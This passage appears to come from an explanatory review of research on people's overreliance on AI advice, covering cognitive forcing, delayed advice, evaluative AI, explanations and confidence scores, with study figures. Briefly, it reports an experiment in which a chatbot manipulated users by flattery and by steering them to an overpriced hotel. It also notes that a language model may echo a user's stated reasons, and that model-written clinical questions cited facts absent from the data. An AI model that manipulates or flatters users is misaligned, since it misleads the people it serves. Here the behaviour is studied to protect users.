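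People were still reluctant to give up their first answers, keeping 41% of the wrong ones that the AI correctly contradicted. Compared with when they made a mistake, they felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but not when they switched to correct advice.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Holding back advice is harder when the AI writes a whole document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead interrupted people between seeing the AI's work and giving their final assessment of it. They gave 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a meeting. For each task, people read a plan and a draft prepared with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

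One group only clicked "Proceed". A second group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed. A third group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A fourth group did both tasks. Everyone then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers checked the feedback for signs that the person had noticed the flaw.

Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who were asked what would happen if a step failed accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions question the most effective at reducing overreliance, but the simple comparisons show only that it worked better than the question about a failed step.

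A second analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than people who had no question (odds ratio 0.45). But it also found that people were more accurate on the flawed plans, while the raw results showed the opposite. The analysis may have had accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round. If so, it would support the assumptions question, but the published results are not enough to tell.

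In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions changed how participants read. Some who had gone straight to the draft went back to the plan, and many returned to source material they had skimmed. In the main experiment, people who answered both questions rated them the most helpful, but answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance. People's opinions of a forcing design are therefore a poor guide to whether it reduces overreliance.

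### Other recent tests

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments that left gaps in the AI's explanations for people to fill in. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the second, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that they reduced it less than full explanations did. If so, the information in the explanation helped more than the effort of completing it.

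*AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or steering them towards an overpriced hotel. Without help, people followed 72% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 54%. People who had to write a reply to the warning before continuing followed 63%, which did not differ significantly from either other figure. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the written reply. The researchers suggest that writing the reply may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

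The same paper cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from a biased AI. Bias may be especially hard for forcing to counter, because a person who shares the AI's bias can think for longer and still agree with it.

These later designs vary widely, and none closely replicates Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Together they suggest that extra effort alone does little to reduce overreliance. It seems more likely to help when it makes people return to evidence that could reveal the mistake, such as a photograph, a pair of faces or the original minutes of a meeting.

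### When friction is worth its cost

As with the order of advice, whether friction improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. Friction corrects a share *g* of the decisions where the AI is wrong and spoils a share *h* of those where it is right:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × g − a × h

In the meal experiment, *g* was about 0.19 for finding the right ingredient and *h* was about 0.05. The next table applies these rates to AIs of different accuracy.

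| AI accuracy | Decisions gained per 100 | Decisions lost per 100 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.6 | 3.0 | +4.6 |
| 75% | 4.8 | 3.8 | +1.0 |
| 92.5% | 1.4 | 4.6 | −3.2 |

The break-even accuracy is about 79%. The simulated AI in the meal experiment had an accuracy close to this, which helps explain why forcing barely changed overall performance. The rates, and so the break-even accuracy, would differ in other tasks.

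Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. With an AI that is right 92.5% of the time, friction in this example would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion were more than about three times as harmful as dismissing a right one. Kokje and colleagues recommend delayed advice in high-risk settings such as passport control and healthcare, where they think scepticism matters more than speed.

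Even when the stakes are high, however, too much scepticism can cause the same harm as too much trust. An officer at passport control could admit an impostor by accepting a false match (overreliance) or by dismissing a correct warning that the faces differ (underreliance). A radiologist could likewise miss pneumonia by trusting a wrong all-clear or by ignoring a correct flag. A hospital would need to know which error is more common before it could tell whether friction would make patients safer.

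Delaying advice also slows people down. A 30-second wait before each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes, and at the rates in the meal experiment it would produce about one more right answer. The delay adds less time if people use the wait to do work they would have done anyway. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment spent about three minutes on each image, so they could have examined much of it before a delayed flag appeared. Someone who needs only a few seconds to compare two faces would spend most of the wait idle.

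Buçinca and colleagues propose using friction only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For example, an AI that is right 92.5% of the time overall might be right in only 60% of the cases where its confidence is low. Friction would then do harm if the designer applied it to every case, but would add almost five correct decisions per 100 low-confidence cases. This works only if the AI can identify the cases where it is less accurate. The software could also adapt to the person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* identifies need for cognition as a particularly relevant trait for this, and Swaroop and colleagues' results suggest requiring a first answer only from people who habitually overrely on AI.

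It is uncertain whether people would tolerate this kind of friction at work. An interviewee in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) expects professionals in medicine and law to be more willing to accept it, but says that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could not abandon the system, because they were being paid to finish the task.

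De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested forcing people to wait or ask for advice in single sessions. After a thousand 30-second delays, a radiologist may still use the time to study the film, or may have learned to look away until the AI's flag appears.

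## What happens when the system asks people for their own interpretation?

A *request for interpretation* asks a person to state what they make of the evidence, with or without a verdict. For example, the screen could ask a radiologist which signs of infection they see in the left lung. This gives the radiologist's thinking a direction, whereas a 30-second delay only gives them time to think. Related designs show the evidence without the AI's answer, so that people have to interpret it themselves.

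In one experiment, people made fewer of the same mistakes as the AI when they saw evidence for every possible answer instead of a recommendation. But evidence can mislead people too. Most of the research also involves members of the public doing low-stakes tasks.

### What to ask for

Designers can ask for several things, and each takes a different kind of thought.

| Request | Example for a chest X-ray | What the person has to do | When it comes |
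|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Is there pneumonia? | Choose an answer | Before the advice |
| A confidence rating | How sure are you? | Judge their own answer | After a verdict, before or after the advice |
| A reading of the evidence | What do you see in the left lung? | Examine the film and describe it | Before the advice or in place of it |
| A reason for accepting or rejecting the advice | Why did you overrule the flag? | Compare the advice with the film | After the advice |
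| A case for the opposite answer | What else could this shadow be? | Look for evidence against the answer they favour | Before the final decision |

Asking for a yes-or-no verdict demands the least of people. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, veterinary radiologists could record one by leaving a preset "no" unchanged. A confidence rating makes people think about their own answer but doesn't require them to look at the X-ray again. A description of the X-ray is harder to give without looking at it.

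People can explain a decision with reasons that aren't specific to the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents who changed a grade explained that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, which would be a reason to follow it on any mammogram. Asking people to argue for the opposite view makes such an answer harder to give, because they have to find evidence against their own view.

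In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) sort possible questions by topic, such as the relevance of a piece of data or the decision-maker's assumptions. They adapted the list from Socratic questioning, a teaching method that probes the reasons behind a belief. They discussed it with five medical and educational researchers but did not test whether the questions improve decisions.

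*Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes questions that prompt people to reason from clarifying questions, which a language model asks to learn a user's preferences before it answers. A clarifying question may improve the advice without getting the user to examine it.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed *evaluative AI* in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always recommends a decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never recommends a decision. Miller argues that most AI advice resembles Bluster's, and that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation.

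His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The software highlights the three reasonably likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, and the doctor chooses which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen might list the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then explore another diagnosis or decide. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin cancer images.

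Miller's case rests partly on research into how experts reason. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but people may choose differently when they have work to finish. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) cautions that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer simple recommendations. Miller proposes evaluative AI only for fairly important decisions that people have time to consider, and he admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

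### Low, medium or high?

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by asking 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

The software measured how strongly each fact supported each price:

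weight of evidence = log [P(fact | this price) / P(fact | any other price)]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are in a good location, compared with 20% of the rest. The ratio is 3, and the weight is its logarithm, which is positive, so a good location counts in favour of a high price. If a good location were less common among high-priced houses than among others, the weight would be negative and a good location would count against a high price. The AI makes its own prediction by adding up the weights for each price and picking the price with the largest total, which works when the three prices are equally common.

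One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third saw no prediction but could explore the evidence for all three prices.

| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Different answer from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
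| Error in stated likelihoods (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Le and colleagues call the first row overreliance and the second underreliance. But two of the groups never saw the AI's answer, so their figures measure only how often their answers matched it. The study also had no group without AI, so we don't know how many people would have made the same mistakes unaided.

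Even so, the third group did best. The AI was right on half the houses, so the first two rows imply that the three groups' accuracy was at most 54%, 52% and 61%, respectively. It may have been lower, because someone who avoided the AI's wrong answer could still have chosen the other wrong price.

The AI's error rate also makes the new design look better than it would with a more accurate AI. Compared with showing a prediction, showing evidence for all three prices cut agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points but raised disagreement with right ones by about 7. If those effects held for other AIs, they would cancel out when the AI was right about 76% of the time, and a more accurate AI would help people more by just giving its prediction.

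People in all three groups were poor at estimating how likely their answers were to be right. The error score is an average of squared gaps, like those Green and Chen used, between the likelihood people gave their answer and whether it was right. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the average for any of the groups.

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new people to explain each choice in writing. Those who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored the evidence and relied on the facts about the house, apparently because they couldn't tell which price the evidence supported. Those who saw evidence for all three prices used it more, and some noticed when two prices had similar support.

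But participants also followed the AI's evidence when it was misleading. For one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive, and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the actual price was high. The AI still influenced people after its recommendation was removed, because its evidence favored one answer.

Physicians may gain less than the house-price results suggest. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Cabitza and others in which giving physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve accuracy. The physicians valued the chance to reflect and were more confident in their final decisions, which is worrying if those decisions were no better.

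### An explanation without an answer

The group that saw evidence for a hidden prediction did badly with house prices, but a similar design had worked well with food. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each person answered three questions about each of eight nutrition facts, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. The first question came before any help, the second came with help for some of the facts, and the third tested what they had learned.

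The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement:

learning = (score afterwards − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has made half the possible improvement and scores 0.5. If the percentage fell, the researchers divided the loss by the earlier percentage instead. They used the same formula to measure how much the AI helped at the time. The last column in the table shows what the same people learned about other facts when they were told only whether their answer was right.

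| What the AI gave | People | Improvement with the AI's help | Learning | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation from the start | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation after a first answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped people choose the right meal, but people learned more than they did from simple feedback only when the AI left out its recommendation. A replication with new participants supported this result.

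The second row shows that people who had committed to their own answer learned no more from the explanation than people who had received only "Correct" or "Not quite". Gajos and Mamykina suggest that those who had committed to an answer may have simply accepted or rejected the recommendation. When a human-first workflow reduces overreliance, people may be relying more on what they already know instead of weighing the AI's reasons.

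The three designs were tested in separate experiments, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within them. The screens also differed. When the explanation appeared alone, green arrows pointed to it, which may have drawn more attention to it. In the other designs, the arrows pointed to the recommended meal.

A more serious limitation is that the AI was always right, so every explanation supported the right answer. If people follow an explanation because they have thought about it, they should also notice when it makes no sense, but the experiment could not test that.

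*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, with help from an AI that was right about 73% of the time. Among people low in need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations (p = 0.04), but they also gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong (p = 0.04). Neither difference was clear among people high in need for cognition.

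The explanations suggest why people could learn something from the AI and still choose wrongly. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant to the person's goal. For a man who wanted to become more flexible, the explanation might be that running let him exercise at the highest intensity he could manage. Someone who read this carefully would learn a fact about running but might also choose the wrong exercises.

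This also helps reconcile the result with the house-price experiment, where hiding the prediction reduced agreement with the AI's mistakes. A list of weights without a price is hard to use, so people in that experiment relied on their own judgement, but a sentence praising running clearly favours the set that includes running. Leaving out the AI's answer probably does little to protect people from it when the explanation makes that answer obvious.

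### Turning the explanation into a question

An AI can also phrase its explanation as a question. "The patient has flu because of a headache" becomes "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have flu?" In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with 204 people who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. People who received questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who received ordinary explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people more eager to check other sources.

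Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the questions. It responds to the claim that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because a 2010 equality bill in Britain was eventually repealed. The AI asked whether the failure of one British bill meant that other government actions would fail too. The question leaves the reader to judge the argument, but it comes close to stating the flaw.

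The AI in this experiment was also always right, so the results don't show whether people would over-rely on a system whose question points to a flaw that isn't there. The benefit was found for flawed statements, and people who became more suspicious of every statement would also catch more of those. To rule that out, a test would have to show that people still accepted valid statements as often as before.

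Doctors have been less impressed. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed a prototype to six spine specialists who already used similar software to choose treatments for chronic back pain. The prototype displayed five questions beside its predictions. The questions included whether it mattered that the patient was 47, close to a warning threshold of 50; when and where on the spine the patient had had surgery; and whether the prediction had changed the specialist's initial judgement, and why.

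The specialists generally thought the questions would not help them reflect much, because the questions covered things they always considered or things that mattered little. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for teaching new doctors about the software's shortcomings. For example, the software takes earlier surgery into account but not how long ago it was, and an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter.

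Six interviews can't show whether questions reduce mistakes. The specialists' opinions also might not predict their behaviour, just as people's ratings didn't predict theirs in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. But the interviews do suggest that a fixed list of questions will seldom help an expert, because a question is only worth asking if it raises something the doctor would otherwise have missed.

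Fischer and colleagues therefore propose having a language model write questions for each case. Separate software first identifies which facts raised or lowered the prediction, and the model turns these into a question, such as why the doctor would choose a treatment despite the factors against it. A small share of the questions mentioned facts, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data. A busy doctor could waste time on these or, worse, assume that the software has information they lack.

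### Choosing the support for each person and case

If explanations alone help some people learn and mislead others, the software could vary what it shows. Buçinca and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, a method in which software learns from data which actions lead to the best results. They applied it to the exercise task in these steps:

1. They described each situation by five facts: the person's need for cognition (low or high), the topic of the question (one of four), whether the AI was right, how well the person had done on that topic so far, and how much they knew at the start. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 situations.
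2. They allowed four kinds of support: nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.
3. They collected data from 142 people, giving each of them different kinds of support more or less at random.
4. They chose a goal. The software's reward for each decision was (1 − λ) × p + λ × d, where p is 1 if the person answered correctly and d is 1 if they later answered a related question correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards only accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.
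5. The software gave every pairing of a situation and a kind of support a score, Q, and went through the data repeatedly, adjusting the scores.
6. In each situation, it then chose the support with the highest score.

The adjustment in step 5 was:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Here α sets how far each result moves the score, and γ sets how much later decisions count. When optimizing for accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0. Suppose showing a recommendation in some situation has a score of 0.40 and α is 0.1. If the next person in that situation answers correctly, the score rises to 0.40 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.46. After many passes through the data, the score roughly reflects how often people answered correctly with that support.

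The data were sparse for scoring 256 pairings. Each of the 142 people made 24 decisions, so each pairing had about 13 decisions on average.

The version designed for accuracy mostly showed recommendations and explanations when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, this version usually gave no help to people high in need for cognition, and gave people low in it either no help or the button. Those two options were nearly the same for the low group, who pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the high group.

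Buçinca and colleagues tested the results in two experiments, with 316 and 964 new people. In both, the accuracy version led to more right answers than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger experiment, it also led to more right answers than both always showing an explanation alone and choosing the support at random. It produced complementarity in some groups. In the smaller experiment, people high in need for cognition were right 59% of the time alone and 75% with this support, while the AI was right 71% of the time. In the larger experiment, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

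These figures are better than a real system could achieve, because the software had information on whether the AI was right. The researchers deliberately used this simplification as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty. With that information, a system could withhold or correct wrong advice every time. A hospital's software would have only an estimate of whether the advice was right, so it would sometimes hide correct advice and show wrong advice.

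Even with perfect knowledge of the AI's mistakes, people did not make full use of its help. They scored 75%. Someone who accepted the AI's advice in the 71.4% of cases where it was right, and had the same 59% accuracy on the rest as when working alone, would have scored 88% (0.714 + 0.286 × 0.59).

Learning was harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, the version designed to improve learning helped people low in need for cognition more than the version designed to improve accuracy. The larger experiment didn't show this advantage, which may be because people had less practice with support.

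Other adaptive designs use different information about the person. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model argued for its own answer when a user's trust was low and for the opposite answer when trust was high. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested software that predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's ability to decide unaided more than ordinary explanations did, without making their assisted decisions less accurate. Predicting a person's choice provides some of the benefit of knowing it without having to ask, though the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

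### When asking could backfire

People may write reasons to fit a choice they have already made. A radiologist who accepts the AI's flag at a glance can justify that choice by describing the patch the AI marked. A radiologist who gives a reading before seeing the advice can't base it on the AI's mark, but can still tailor it to a first impression.

The written explanations in the house-price experiment raise the same doubt. One participant wrote that they had rejected the AI's prediction because it overlooked that the house was very old. That may have been the real reason, or the participant may have thought of it afterwards. A researcher could test this by changing the age of the house and seeing whether the participant's answer changed. Le and colleagues collected these explanations in a separate experiment because they expected that writing them would make people think harder. They used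 that experiment to study people's reasoning, so it does not show whether writing explanations improved people's decisions.

Stating a view may also make people cling to it. Deutsch and Gerard's students stuck more firmly to answers they had written down, and Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion better than the adviser's. Spelling out those reasons could make the imbalance worse. (If the adviser is a language model that can read them, it may also start to agree with them.)

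In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who reasoned aloud to a diagnosis before seeing the advice still gained more from good advice that contradicted them than physicians who did not diagnose first. This is evidence against the idea that putting an interpretation into words makes people defend it against advice. Asking people to describe what they see, without giving a diagnosis, might reduce that risk further. A radiologist who has written "patchy shadow in the left lung" has less to defend than one who has written "no pneumonia", because the shadow fits several diagnoses. None of these experiments directly compared asking for a description with asking for a diagnosis.

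Some people will not make the effort. Le and colleagues discarded 109 of 1,140 written explanations, almost a tenth, for poor quality, even though they paid participants and offered a bonus for accuracy. In *AI Watchdog*, requiring people to write a reply to a warning did not clearly work better than the warning alone. If a hospital required a written reason for every X-ray, staff would probably often repeat the same sentence.

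People do not always mind effort. Exploring evidence for three prices took no longer than reading a recommendation. In the smaller exercise experiment, people low in need for cognition who learned more also enjoyed the task more. Learning more did not come with less enjoyment in either experiment.

Broader research on reliance gives little reason to assume that any such design will work. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tested many kinds of intervention. Seven found that people's reliance matched the quality of the advice better, five found that it matched worse, and six found no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices.

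Designs that ask people to think may also help most those who already enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When Gajos and Mamykina gave people explanations without recommendations, those high in this trait achieved 39% of the possible improvement, compared with 26% for the others. The two groups learned about equally from ordinary feedback.

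## How do explanations, confidence scores and extra opinions change reliance?

AI advice usually comes with other information. When an AI flags pneumonia on a chest image, for example, the doctor may also see a box around the suspicious patch, a confidence score of 82%, a paragraph of reasoning or a colleague's opinion. Designers hope these additions will help people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In experiments, they have often made people either more willing or less willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. They seem most likely to help people tell good advice from bad when they make the AI's mistakes easy to see.

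### Explanations that persuade

People hope that explanations will expose bad advice by showing the bad reasons behind it. For example, if software flags pneumonia because of a label in the corner of the X-ray, a radiologist who can see this will ignore the flag.

In early experiments, people did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. But in the studies compared in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the AI alone did better still, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have raised their scores. In one study, people identified deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help, while the AI scored 87%.

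Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some people saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For the law-school questions, it was a written argument of one or two sentences.

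People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when an explanation was added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

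The way the law-school explanations were written may be the reason. Those for the right answers came from a textbook, and one of the researchers wrote those for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. Participants therefore couldn't recognise a wrong answer by a clumsy explanation and had to find the flaw in the argument, which is the skill the questions test.

Book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily catch most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews on their own. Participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have noticed these mistakes and trusted the AI less.

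Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's top two answers whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but were no more accurate overall.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* responds to these results by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they gain by catching its mistakes. Reading an argument about a law-school question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so an explanation gives people little reason to check the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when checking it is much easier than doing the task.

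The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and for some people it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall. In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the route did not clearly change overreliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance. It also improved accuracy in those mazes in an exploratory analysis.

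How easily people could read the explanation also affected overreliance. People who received the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") had to trace it through the maze themselves, and they overrelied about as much as people who received no explanation. But when the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

People also overrelied on the AI less when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes and checking always reveals the right exit, checking is worth up to 10 cents per maze at the higher rate but only a fifth of a cent at the lower.

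The results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because the route fully proves that the exit is right, and a wrong exit always comes with a visible error. A box on an X-ray proves much less, because it can surround a real shadow that has nothing to do with pneumonia, so a radiologist still has to work out what the shadow is.

### The answer first, then the reasons

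Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer by revealing them one at a time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They could change their answer and their confidence at each stage.

| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
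| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. It also didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes, since people were right in 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong, both before and after seeing the explanation. The explanations were heat maps or paragraphs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

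Explanations worked much better in another experiment in the same paper. Eighty students each answered ten law-school admission questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
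| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better whether its answer was right or wrong, which suggests they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They also beat the AI's score of 60%. One reason may be that the questions and explanations were both verbal, so students could compare them directly, whereas a written explanation of a visual pattern has to be translated back into shapes.

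The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had written persuasive arguments for wrong answers. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have made its errors easier to spot. But each group had only 20 students, and the two experiments differed in both the AI and the task, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

### Boxes and reasoning for doctors

AI explanations in medical imaging often mark a region of the image. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested such marks but gave physicians only correct advice, so it cannot show whether marks also make wrong advice more convincing.

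In a 2024 experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on about three-quarters of the X-rays and wrong on the rest. Some physicians saw a box around the region the AI's diagnosis was based on. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
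|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes clearly improved physicians' accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, partly because each physician saw so few wrong suggestions. The researchers also combined agreement with the advice and time spent on it into one measure of how quickly physicians went along with the AI. Physicians scored higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong, so they seem to have accepted boxed advice with less checking. Every physician received one of the two explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether a box is better or worse than no explanation.

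In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans, some with help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

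Part of that benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where its output was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases where AI help made the most difference, so it does not show that the reasoning was useless.

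A third format, a list of five possible diagnoses, seemed to make wrong advice more influential. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis 63–80% of the time, compared with 25–31% for those who saw a single diagnosis and 30% for those who saw the reasoning. A list ranked by likelihood may just make its first entry look well considered, even though doctors list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. But GPT-4 erred on different cases in each format, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

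Of seven imaging studies in the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, four found that explanations were associated with higher trust in AI, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. Trust can also fall while accuracy rises. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that clinicians gave lower trust ratings to an AI that displayed how much each symptom had contributed (4.62) than to a standard clinical score (4.95).

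### Confidence scores

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right. If the software gives 100 films a score of 80%, its suggested diagnosis should be right for about 80 of them.

Calibration alone does not help people tell good advice from bad. The confidence score must also vary from case to case. Software that is right on 75% of films and gives every film a score of 75% is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the score which films it got wrong.

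Suppose the AI reads 100 films, giving 50 a confidence score of 90% and the other 50 a score of 60%, and both scores are accurate. It is right on 45 of the first group and 30 of the second, or 75 in all. A radiologist who is right on 70 of the 100 alone follows the AI on the high-scoring films and ignores it on the others. Whether this works depends on which films the radiologist finds hard.

| | AI right | Radiologist right, if errors are unrelated | Radiologist right, if both find the same films hard |
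|---|---|---|---|
| 50 films scored at 90% | 45 | 35 | 43 |
| 50 films scored at 60% | 30 | 35 | 27 |
| Result of following only high scores | | 45 + 35 = 80 | 45 + 27 = 72 |

In the first case, the radiologist outperforms the AI. In the second, the same sensible-looking policy does worse than always following the AI, because the radiologist is no more accurate than the AI on the films that are hard for it.

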